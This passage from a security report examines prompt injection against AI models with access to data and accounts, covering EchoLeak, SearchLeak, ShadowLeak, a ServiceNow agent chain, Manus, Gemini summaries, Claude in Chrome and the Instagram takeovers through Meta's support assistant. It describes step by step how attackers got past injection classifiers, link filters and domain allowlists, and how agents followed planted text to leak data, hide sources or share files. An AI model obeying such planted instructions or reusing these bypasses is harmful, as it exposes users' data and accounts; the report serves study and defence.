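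They also argue that some cases are undecidable for any agent, however well trained. Paul might be passing on Helen's note of approval at her request, or he might have forged an identical note. If the agent cannot verify the note, it has the same information in both cases, so it must grant access with the same probability, p. It refuses the honest Paul with probability 1 − p and admits the dishonest one with probability p. These error rates add to 1, so the company can lower one only by raising the other. A defence that ignores everything in attachments sets p to 0, so it turns away every contractor who relies on a genuine note.

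The argument applies only where the agent can't verify the claim, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim that every deployment has such cases. If the agent can ask Helen through her own authenticated account, it can tell the two requests apart. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) includes a defence of this kind, in which the agent disregards forwarded consent and waits for a direct reply from the person concerned. The check must not depend on the source under suspicion. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents rightly distrusted an email that appeared to come from their owner, but then tried to confirm the owner's identity through the owner's Discord account, which might have been compromised.

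### The comparison with SQL injection

Planting instructions in text, known as prompt injection, resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases through web forms. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, groups both attacks with confused-deputy attacks. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be prevented in a similar way.

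A language model has no separate input reserved for data, so filters, labels and training can only make an attack less likely to work. David C concludes that some risk will remain, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate it. He adds that attacks on databases peaked only around 2010, more than a decade after their discovery, because many websites had been built without protection. He fears that companies will repeat this mistake with language models.

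An attacker who targets a database must use the exact punctuation that its software recognises, so a programmer can neutralise those characters. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, language models also responded to approximations, and many attacks still worked when the researchers replaced straight quotation marks with curly ones or even dollar signs. A filter that removed every character an attacker might use would also damage ordinary file paths and web addresses.

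### Could better-trained models learn the boundary?

A model may not need a built-in boundary between instructions and other text if it can learn to distinguish them reliably. People have no separate channel for instructions either, but a competent clerk wouldn't open a safe just because she received a letter asking her to. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) predicts that a "maximally intelligent AI model" would resist social engineering better than a human, but that this won't always be feasible or affordable.

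Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI says that early models often obeyed simple commands inserted into a Wikipedia article, and that attackers have since had to use more elaborate deception. GPT-5.2's low failure rate against ordinary planted instructions also suggests that training helps. But a model could achieve that rate by recognising familiar attacks, without reliably identifying where text came from. It might then fail against a new kind of attack.

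In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how several models internally represent the source of text. Developers mark each piece of text with a role tag, which indicates whether it came from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. The researchers put identical passages inside different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user's request but carried a tool tag. The classifier put the probability that this text came from a tool at only 9% to 20%, depending on the model, which shows that the wording had largely overridden the tag. This confusion also predicted whether attacks on agents would work. Across 1,000 attacks, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

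In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that they could distinguish instructions from data in a model's internal activity, even when the content and format changed. They could also reduce attacks by altering that activity, but an alteration that worked for one source of outside text often worked poorly for another. A model may therefore represent the distinction internally without consistently using it to choose its actions.

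Neither study rules out large improvements, and newer models may separate sources much better than the ones tested. But training can only make a model tend to separate sources, not guarantee that it always will, and an attacker who can send many emails needs only one to succeed. OpenAI seems to accept this. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), and according to The Decoder it called deterministic guarantees "challenging".

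More capable models might also become better at spotting lies. Paul could give himself away by misspelling Helen's name in the attachment or citing an approval procedure that doesn't exist. If he makes no such mistake, even a more intelligent agent can't tell whether Helen approved, because its context would be the same whether the request was honest or forged. Parameterised queries don't solve this problem for databases either. They stop Paul's text from running as a command, but if he types a false approval into a form, the database still stores it.

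## What have researchers shown against deployed assistants?

Paul and his attachment are invented, but researchers have planted similar text where commercial assistants would read it. They typically test on their own accounts, tell the vendor privately, and publish after the vendor has had time to respond. A serious flaw may receive a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. These disclosures are good evidence that an attack worked on a particular product, especially when the vendor then fixed the flaw. Most come from companies that sell security products, so their claims about the wider danger need more caution than their accounts of what they did.

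### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's files and messages. Outsiders can't query it, but they can email an employee whose mailbox it searches. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, used this opening to extract company data with a single email. Ravia, the team's head, described the attack that May in the report *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). Reddy and Gujral (2025) later wrote an academic case study of it, *EchoLeak*. They used only public information and did not reproduce the attack, so the technical details still depend on Aim Labs' account.

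The attack used the access rights of the employee who received the email. When she asked a question, Copilot could search her mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, as well as internal SharePoint sites. If the search also returned the attacker's email, his instructions entered the model's context along with the company's data. They directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information it had and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Any request for that address would send him the information.

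First, the search had to return the email. Many retrieval systems convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then select the passages closest to the question, so an email about one subject tends to come up only when someone asks about that subject. Ravia's team wrote one long email, expecting the system to divide it into passages, and gave the parts headings on different office matters, such as onboarding and leave. They had also considered altering a few characters in each copy of the text. With one of OpenAI's models for comparing passages, this lowered the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7 out of 1. Two phrases on unrelated subjects scored higher. But the team did not know which model Copilot used, so they relied on the headings. Ravia reports that Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but does not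 say how often.

Microsoft had several safeguards, and the researchers found a way past each one:

1. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions. The researchers addressed theirs to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the email resembled an ordinary request from one person to another.
2. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. Its filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one. At this stage, the employee would still have had to click.
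3. The researchers used the same gap to put an image in the answer. A browser loads images automatically, which made the click unnecessary.
4. The browser would load images only from an approved list of domains, which excluded the attacker's server. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web addresses on request, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.

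An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint for the last step and required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams version did not require this. The email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" not to refer to it, so Copilot did not list it as a source for its answer. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image or link.

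The employee had to ask Copilot something that brought up the email, even though the attack is called "zero-click". She did not have to open the email or do anything unusual.

Copilot retrieved only data that the employee was entitled to see. The failure came when text from outside the organisation determined what Copilot did with that data. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", but it fits the definition of a confused deputy. The software developer Simon Willison sees no new pattern in the attack and no need for a new term, and the older term seems sufficient. Reddy and Gujral describe the result as "full privilege escalation", which is too strong because the attacker gained no account or permission, only a copy of information in Copilot's context.

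Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025 and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. Its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), says the flaw let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft marks the flaw as fully mitigated, not exploited and requiring no action from customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings assume that an attack requires no privileges and no user action.

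Microsoft has said little publicly about how the repair works. Reddy and Gujral mention reported changes that strip some links and images from outside content and let customers restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Ravia's report for Aim Labs says that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Labs' question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Both could be true if the setting was introduced with the repair, but Aim Labs does not say when it became available.

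*Trust No AI* (2024) records a use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system that predates EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral call the first known case. In February 2024 a researcher found that a phishing email could make Copilot retrieve sensitive information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link. The user had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak required no click. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024.

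### SearchLeak

*SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026 by the data-security company Varonis, describes a separate flaw in Copilot's enterprise search, CVE-2026-42824. It is easy to confuse with EchoLeak because both attacks ended with a Microsoft service passing stolen data to the attacker. But EchoLeak required Copilot to retrieve an email, while SearchLeak required the victim to click a link to Microsoft's own website.

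Copilot's search page can take a query from the web address, so a link can open the page with a search already filled in. Copilot treated this text as instructions and carried them out when the page opened. By opening the link, the victim submitted the attacker's command without typing or reading it. A model that obeyed its user but never a retrieved document would still have complied, because the command arrived where the user's own requests go.

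Two further safeguards failed. Copilot converted any web code in its answers into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the attacker's image before the conversion. The list of approved domains would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search then sent a request from its own servers to the attacker's address, with the stolen data included.

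The published example extracts only an email's subject line, where some services put a sign-in code. Varonis says an attacker could also have reached calendar entries, SharePoint documents and other files, because Copilot searched with all the victim's permissions. It also says the flaw enabled account takeover. That is plausible if an attacker can trigger a code and read it before it expires, but the published example doesn't show this.

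Microsoft rated the flaw critical and repaired it on its own servers in early June, before Varonis published, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. Thailand's national computer emergency team found no reports of active exploitation, according to its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*. The repair of EchoLeak had evidently not removed every approved service that could relay data to an outsider, because a year later Bing could be used as Teams had been.

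### The same weakness in other assistants

Other vendors' assistants have also combined private data, outside text and a way to send information out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when the user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions for Deep Research to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request might leave no trace in the user's browser or her employer's monitoring. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The disclosure did not show that anyone had used the attack against real users.

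Researchers also hijacked ChatGPT through its connection to Google Drive. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes an attacker who needs only the victim's email address to gain access to her Drive. In the demonstration, ChatGPT searched for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and sent them out through an invisible image. Anyone with a key can use the service it unlocks until the owner cancels the key, so a leak can give an attacker lasting access even though no permission has changed. OpenAI blocked that particular injection and paid a bounty of $1,111.

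In November 2026, the security firm NebuSec showed that a malicious webpage could extract a user's private conversations and stored memories from Muse, Meta's personal agent, without triggering a request for approval. According to The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker could extend the method to reach the credentials Muse holds for connected accounts. NebuSec demonstrated the attack only in a laboratory and says Muse's team has fixed the weaknesses.

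### A ServiceNow agent that recruited another

Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software-security company AppOmni, found a way to make ServiceNow's Now Assist agents work together for an attacker. In what he called a second-order injection, the attacker places text where a fairly harmless agent will read it, and that agent calls on a more powerful one. Costello said in The Hacker News (2025) this "isn't a bug in the AI", since the agents were behaving as expected under certain default settings.

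According to AppOmni, Now Assist agents can find one another and share work without a fixed workflow if their model supports it, they belong to the same team, and an administrator has left them "discoverable". All three conditions hold by default when agents are published to the same chat channel, so an administrator can create a team without realising it. When one agent can't finish a task, a component called the Orchestrator looks for another agent on the team that can.

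Costello deployed several ServiceNow agents that only an administrator could use. One read incident tickets and categorised them, and another could read, create and update records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user put instructions in the description of his own ticket. When the administrator set the first agent to work on it, the second agent read a ticket that the user was not allowed to see and copied its contents into his ticket, where he could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

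The agents had the administrator's rights because Now Assist normally runs them as the person who starts the conversation. The administrator is allowed to see both tickets, so a check on her rights passes, even though the instructions came from a user who is allowed to see only his own.

The agents in this worked example read one record and altered another, but nobody's role changed. Costello writes that in other tests he used more complex instructions to make an agent assign the administrator role to a malicious user. He doesn't show those tests step by step, so this claim has less support than the copied ticket. The record agent in his example could work only on tickets and similar task records, so the role change presumably required a different agent or tool. Costello adds that he could email data out of the system where outgoing mail was enabled.

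ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intentional, and it updated its documentation. Customers therefore have to reduce the risk through their own settings, for example by requiring a person to supervise powerful tools or putting agents with different duties on separate teams. Costello says the attack works only when the tools run without supervision. His employer, AppOmni, had a commercial interest in the finding, since on 19 November it announced a product to protect Now Assist agents (AppOmni, 2025). However, ServiceNow's response confirms the underlying behaviour. Neither company has reported an attack that used this behaviour.

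### Manus and the warning that came late

Manus is a general-purpose agent that can run code and read a user's mail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test of its Gmail connection that security researchers at Salt Labs disclosed in October 2026. The researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction, which Manus identified as malicious and warned the account's owner about.

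The researchers concluded that Manus had started to follow the instruction and that a security mechanism had interrupted it. If so, the defence depended on recognising the danger before the action was complete. They tried several disguises and eventually found a rarely used way of encoding a program. Manus appeared to be trying only to decode the text, but in doing so it ran the program, and it warned the owner only afterwards.

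Manus did not keep the content of an email separate from the code that the agent's machine would run. Salt Labs used a harmless statement, so the test did not steal mail or change a permission. It showed that an outsider could run code in Manus's environment, but not how far that code could reach into the owner's connected accounts. The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and say that the attack no longer works. TechRadar mentions no criminal use of it.

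SearchLeak had a similar fault, since Copilot made its answer safe only after the browser had acted on it. The order would matter just as much in an access decision. If an agent adds Paul to the finance group and then reports his email as suspicious, he can read the folder until somebody removes him.

### A false warning in Gemini's summaries

An attacker may only need the assistant to write text. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, a bug bounty platform for generative AI. The attacker hides an instruction in an email, in text too small and pale to see. When the recipient asks Google's Gemini to summarise the email, the hidden text causes Gemini to add a false warning that the recipient's password has been compromised, with a phone number to call.

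Gemini did not keep an outsider's text separate from its own account of that text. The attacker used only Gemini's permission to read the email and received nothing directly. The recipient had to request the summary, believe the warning and call the number, where someone could ask for her password. 0DIN rated the risk moderate because the method works in bulk email but still needs the victim's help.

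It is less clear than with EchoLeak whether the flaw has been fixed. Figueroa writes that researchers had reported similar attacks in 2024 and that the technique still worked despite Google's published defences. IT Brew's *In summary* reports that a security specialist tried it on 15 July 2025, five days after the disclosure, and found that it still worked. Gemini's answer now began with a note about a hidden warning in the email's signature, which might have alerted a careful reader. Google's spokesman said the company was continually strengthening its defences and had not yet seen active attacks of this kind.

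### An email that shared a victim's files

The clearest published example of a change to access rights is in *Claude in Chrome*, by the security company Zenity. It examines a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude operate websites for its user. The researchers sent an apparently friendly email with hidden instructions. When the victim asked Claude to summarise her latest emails, Claude followed the instructions and ran the researchers' code in her browser. Because she was already signed in to her accounts, websites treated the code's requests as her own.

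Zenity first copied the victim's inbox, then gave an attacker's account permission to edit every file in her Google Drive. Changing her password would not revoke that permission, because it belonged to the attacker's account. In the extension's more cautious mode, the victim approved a plan that listed Google Drive as a site Claude could use, but she was never asked about sharing her files with a stranger.

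The researchers also took over accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai. They started a sign-in or password reset in the victim's name, then used the extension to collect the code or link emailed to her. This defeated authentication, because those services accepted the attacker as the victim. The Drive attack instead changed authorisation by letting the attacker in under his own name.

Zenity reported the underlying flaw to Anthropic in December 2025 and the account takeovers in January 2026. Anthropic closed the first report as "informative" and ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure programme. When Zenity published its findings, it said the vulnerabilities remained but reported no attacks on real users. Its companion research on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, had related results. According to SecurityWeek, one planted comment in a thread on X could redirect the agent, and the two projects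 together demonstrated account takeovers, phishing and unauthorised purchases on Amazon.

An earlier flaw in Manus affected access to a machine instead of to files. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* explains that planted instructions could make the agent open part of its own cloud computer to the public internet without asking a person. That computer ran a code editor whose password was stored in a local file.

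### Leaked data, misled readers and changed rights

The main cases fall into three groups, according to what the attacker obtained. The October Manus test fits none of them because the researchers ran code but did not use it for anything.

| Case | Entry point | Rights borrowed | User's action | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Employee's access to company data | Ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email | Leaked data | Fixed |
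| SearchLeak | Link to Microsoft's site | Employee's access to company data | Click the link | Leaked data | Fixed |
| ServiceNow, worked example | Support ticket | Administrator's | Have an agent process the ticket | Leaked data through an altered record | Called intended; documentation updated |
| Gemini summary | Email | Permission to read the email | Ask for a summary, then believe it | Misled reader | General defences strengthened |
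| ServiceNow, other tests | Planted text; details unpublished | Not specified | Not specified | Administrator role assigned, by the researcher's account | Called intended; documentation updated |
| Claude in Chrome, Drive attack | Email | User's signed-in browser session | Ask for a summary; approve a plan | Changed file permissions | Report closed as informative |
| Manus, October 2026 | Email | Agent's ability to run code | Not specified | Code run, with no further harm shown | Fixed |

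Data leaks are the most common result in these studies, perhaps because they require the fewest capabilities. An assistant must be able to read data to answer questions about it, and a link or an image can be enough to send that data to an attacker. To change a permission, an attacker needs an agent that has a tool for doing so or that, like Claude in Chrome, can operate any website its user can.

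None of these attacks targeted a product whose main task is to judge access requests, such as C1's agents or Microsoft's in Entra. In the attacks that changed permissions, the agent followed planted instructions and used rights its user already had. It did not misjudge a request. These cases therefore show little about how a deployed product would treat Paul's forged approval, which contains no instruction.

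The demonstrations also can't show how often such attacks happen or succeed. None of the accounts gives a success rate. TechRadar mentions Salt Labs' failed attempts on Manus, but not how many. A researcher can rewrite an email until it works and then publish that version, and the resulting video can look the same whether the attack works every time or once in a thousand emails. The researchers also chose the settings, and vendors rarely disclose how many customers use the same ones.

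Statements that nobody exploited a flaw are useful, but their reliability depends on who looked and what records existed. EchoLeak remained open for about four months after its discovery, and for an unknown period before that. Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service that relayed the data, so it was well placed to search for earlier attacks, but its advisory does not explain how it concluded that there were none. Customers were less able to search because the attack hid its source from the user. With ShadowLeak, even an employer that monitored all its own computers might have had no record of an attack.

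Researchers also choose targets they can test. Anyone can install a browser extension or subscribe to a consumer assistant, but an outsider would struggle to test an agent that approves access inside a bank. So the lack of a published attack on such an agent is only weak evidence that it would resist one.

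## What have real attackers done?

The best-documented criminal attack on an assistant with power over accounts took place in spring 2026, when attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to let them in, much as a locked-out owner would. They used no hidden text. Criminals have also sent emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants, like those in researchers' demonstrations, but it is much less clear whether those emails have worked.

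### The Instagram takeovers

Recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog that Krebs on Security (2026) quotes. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending AI support to every Facebook and Instagram account. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the assistant could reset passwords, and Meta's product page promised "Solutions, not just suggestions".

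Attackers shared videos of their method on Telegram. An attacker first used a VPN to make his internet connection appear to come from near the account owner's home. He started a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and asked it to link the account to his own email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. He typed the code into the chat and could then set a new password.

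The code proved only that he could read mail at the address he had just supplied, which was no evidence that he owned the account. His apparent location was weak evidence too, since anyone can fake a location with a VPN. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, the system should have rejected any address that did not already belong to the account, but a bug caused it to send the reset link anyway. SecurityWeek quotes the same explanation from Meta's letter to Maine's attorney general.

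This was a failure of authentication. Once an attacker had set a new password, Instagram treated him as the owner and, as designed, let him do whatever she could, including read her direct messages. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) warned users that an attacker might also have got into any Facebook or Threads account they had connected.

The attackers typed their requests directly to the assistant, so this was not indirect prompt injection, and a defence that stopped the model from obeying outside documents would have made no difference. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes it as both prompt injection and a confused deputy attack. "Confused deputy" fits better, because the assistant could start a reset on accounts that the person in the chat had no right to enter. Resetting passwords was the assistant's job,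 so the attackers did not need to override its instructions. They only had to give it false evidence by claiming that the account was theirs.

### How many accounts the attackers reached

According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April 2026, Meta discovered it more than six weeks later, on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. Attackers may have exploited the flaw even earlier, because Telegram users were discussing it in March, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*.

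Reports disagree about whether 20,225 is the minimum or maximum number of people whose accounts were compromised. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the first report on the Maine notice, gave the number as "at least" 20,225. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* also said "at least", but added further down that Meta calls the figure an upper bound.

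Meta's letters support the wording "potentially affected". Meta counted people without two-factor authentication whose password someone had reset through the tool and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. It called the result an upper bound because some of those people may have used the tool to get back into their own accounts, so attackers probably took over fewer accounts. The confusion may come from Maine's form, which has a box for the number of "persons affected" but no box for indicating that the number is uncertain.

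Neither the listing nor the letter states whether the total is worldwide. Nebraska had 37 potentially affected users, so it and Maine account for 67 of the 20,225, or about 0.3%, although they hold roughly 1% of the US population. If attackers had picked Americans evenly, most of the people counted would live abroad, but attackers who wanted valuable usernames had no reason to pick evenly.

Some attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy at high prices. The hackers behind one video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security. Others posted pro-Iranian images from the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior official of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed the hack of the White House account, the most famous takeover in the coverage, but disputed that the hackers had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers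 asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

### Did two-factor authentication help?

Early reports by Quartz (2026) and The Decoder said that attackers bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Quartz attributed this to the flaw, and The Decoder wrote that they bypassed it "entirely".

The letter contradicts this. According to Meta, an attacker who had reset the password could log in if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. If the owner had enabled it, the system could still send the attacker a reset link, but he could not log in with the new password. Krebs on Security reported that the attackers who released the video said their method had failed against every account with two-factor authentication. They were boasting about the attack and had little reason to understate it, so their agreement with Meta is fairly strong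 evidence.

Meta's count of 20,225 can't confirm the point because it excludes accounts with two-factor authentication. There may also have been a second way in. The Decoder repeats a claim from a blog called The CyberSec Guru that some attackers defeated Instagram's automated identity check with fake selfie videos generated from the victim's public photographs. Meta's letter does not mention this. If it happened, Instagram had another authentication weakness that repairing the email check would not fix.

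### Meta's response

On the day it identified the attack, Meta switched off the support tool and cancelled the reset links that the faulty code had produced. It then put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint that required users to authenticate again, and told the owners to choose new passwords. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other services. By 12 June, Meta had said in a notice to users that the bug was fixed. In that notice, it blamed "a bug in our account recovery system" and did not mention AI.

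The takeovers may not have stopped at once. Meta's spokesman said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the issue. On Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the same Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web, which cites TechCrunch. Some of those users may have lost their accounts earlier and only just noticed, or may have run into Meta's own checkpoint. The people on Telegram were selling stolen accounts, so they had a reason to appear able to get more.

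### Was the assistant at fault?

Meta maintains in its letters that the support tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". A spokesperson told Gizmodo (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*) that some internal backend checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. On this account, the assistant passed on a request, as a web form might have, and the ordinary software behind it should have rejected it.

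The security writer Bruce Schneier blames the decision to use a chatbot at all. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he guesses that Meta has blocked this tactic, but says that attackers have many others and that nobody can block them as a class. He concludes that chatbots built on language models "are not trustworthy enough for this application". He published this the day before Meta sent its letters, so he was not responding to its explanation. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots, like human support staff, are eager to help and open to persuasion.

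Other critics agree with Meta that a check was missing. The Decoder argues that a password reset needed a firm check outside the conversation, such as a confirmation sent to the owner's existing address, and that the assistant could start a reset without one. They disagree with Meta about whether this was a bug in a sound design or a sign that Meta had launched the assistant before it was safe.

The explanations predict different results from a repair. If the missing check caused the takeovers, Meta can restore it, switch the same assistant back on, and expect this attack to fail however the attacker words the request. Even if the attacker completely fooled the model, the reset link would go only to an address that the owner had registered. If the main problem is that attackers can persuade the assistant to do things it shouldn't, restoring the check will stop this attack, but attackers will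 move on to whatever else the assistant has the power to do.

Meta's repair is hard to apply to an owner who has lost access to both her account and her old email address. A strict email check would keep her out. If the tool makes an exception, something has to judge whether her story is true, and an attacker can tell the same story. If the model makes that judgement, Schneier's objection applies even if the email check works perfectly. If Meta sends her to a human reviewer or another form of authentication, the objection is much weaker, but recovery is less likely to be quick and automated. Meta does not explain in its letter how a relaunched tool would treat her.

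Meta's explanation has better support for the takeovers it counted. The videos show attackers making a plain request, with no elaborate attempt to deceive the model. An ordinary web form that lacked the same check would also have let them in, and a working check would have stopped them even if they had completely deceived the assistant. But this does not show that the assistant could resist persuasion, because these attackers barely needed to persuade it.

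According to The Decoder, The CyberSec Guru described a second method, through Facebook's recovery process, in which attackers talked the assistant into a supposed special mode and gave it false evidence that someone had hacked the account. If this worked, it is a real example of the problem the critics describe. But the claim rests on a single blog, and The Decoder gives no number of victims.

Meta also has an interest in blaming a fixable bug rather than a product it wants to relaunch. Its letters include no conversations or logs that outsiders could use to check its explanation.

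### The same failure with human staff

A human support agent might not have verified the attacker's identity, although The Next Web asserts that one would have. Clorox, which makes cleaning products, alleges that human staff at its own help desk failed to verify an attacker's identity.

Clorox hired the IT services company Cognizant in 2013 to run its employee help desk, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 a criminal phoned the desk, posed as an employee, and got access to Clorox's network without any identity check. Benzinga reports that Clorox says this happened several times that day and that it has recordings. The lawsuit includes three partial transcripts that Clorox claims show staff resetting passwords without asking for even an employee number or a manager's name (Carrier Management,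 2025).

According to Clorox's complaint, as quoted by CISO2CISO, help-desk staff were supposed to direct callers to a self-service tool called MyID. If MyID was unavailable, they were supposed to ask for the caller's MyID username and manager's name before resetting anything. Clorox sued Cognizant on 22 July 2025 over an attack that caused an estimated $380 million in damages, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025). Cognizant disputes the claims, saying that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and that it performed them reasonably.

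If the allegations are true, in both cases a check could be skipped and no later step blocked the request. A member of staff could hand over a password without following Clorox's rule about identity. Meta intended its system to check the address, but the system could send a link without doing so.

The comparison gives reason to doubt that replacing the assistant with a person would have been enough, but one disputed lawsuit can't show whether people or assistants make more mistakes. The attacks also differed in how easily others could repeat them. The caller in the Clorox case had to persuade a person on each call. Anyone who watched the Telegram video could make the same request about another account and get in through the same fault. But Meta could close that route for everyone at once, whereas an employer has to retrain every member of staff and rely on them to remember the training.

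### Phishing emails with a second reader

On 7 October 2026, the email-security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that used indirect prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine, each message had one lure for the employee and another for the employee's AI assistant.

To the employee, the email looked like ordinary internal correspondence. Its attachment was password-protected, which makes it harder for security software to inspect, and the password was in the body of the email. Opening the attachment would have led to malware or the theft of her credentials. The sender and recipient addresses were the same, and the message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation.

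The hidden text was written for an assistant that summarises the inbox. If the employee overlooked the email, her assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent, leading her to open it. An outsider's text could thus shape the assistant's own account of it, as happened in the Gemini demonstration. The assistant would not need the power to change permissions, because the attacker would gain access later by signing in with credentials that the employee had given away.

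Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was. The magazine reported no case in which an assistant followed the hidden text or an employee opened the attachment because of it. The campaign shows that criminals are trying this technique, but not that it works.

Unlike the campaign, Barracuda's other examples are better read as illustrations of what an attacker could write. Infosecurity Magazine calls them "real-world examples" but names no victim and reports no result for any of them. One is an invoice with hidden instructions for an assistant to list a change to a supplier's bank details as a priority. Another is a CV with instructions for a screening tool to give the candidate full marks. In a third, someone tells a support bot that it is in maintenance mode so that it will reveal its configuration. The last, and the closest to an access system, is a poisoned web page that could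 lead a coding assistant to add a credential-stealing line to a program's sign-in code.

Other companies have seen similar emails. Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum about recent attacks that use emails with both a formatted and a plain-text version. The employee's mail program shows her only the formatted version, while the plain-text version contains a prompt injection that an AI system might pick up. Sublime Security found phishing emails that hid long stretches of harmless text, including a whole romance novel, apparently to make an AI filter classify the message as safe. Its threat detection engineer said in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* that he had seen a few dozen unique cases in one week, but "did not see it work".

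Some hidden text in emails is meant to evade spam filters, not to instruct a language model. On 9 February, Microsoft saw a sharp rise in alerts from a detector for invisible characters, which can carry secret instructions to an AI assistant. Researchers examined a sample of the emails and found no instructions. The senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them. That pattern accounted for about 96% of the flagged volume, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns*. A count of emails with hidden characters could therefore greatly exaggerate the number of attacks on AI assistants.

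### What public reports leave out

An email-security company can examine the messages that reach its filters, but it normally can't see what a customer's assistant did with one that got through. Its reports are therefore much better evidence of attempted attacks than of successful ones. Barracuda's earlier report, which IDM's *Threat Spotlight* summarises, has the same limitation. Barracuda said it had found malicious prompts in real emails, but it described only as a possibility that an AI system could escalate help-desk tickets without verification and so give an attacker access.

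Meta could see both the requests and the results, but it published few of them. In its letter, it did not say how many attempts failed, how many honest users recovered their accounts through the same tool, or whether the assistant ever refused a suspicious request. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate an attack success rate. Meta also said it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

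The Instagram takeovers became public partly because the attackers advertised them and the victims were locked out. A wrongly approved request inside a company might produce neither sign. If the help desk's agent accepted Paul's forged approval, he would appear in the finance group as an ordinary member, with a reason beside his name, and Helen would not lose any access. Even if someone discovered the mistake, the company might correct it privately.

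Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Darktrace sells email security and has no obvious reason to understate the threat, so confirmed cases probably were rare. That could be because few attacks succeed, or because few organisations keep the records needed to recognise one.

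## How accurate are models' access decisions when nobody is attacking?

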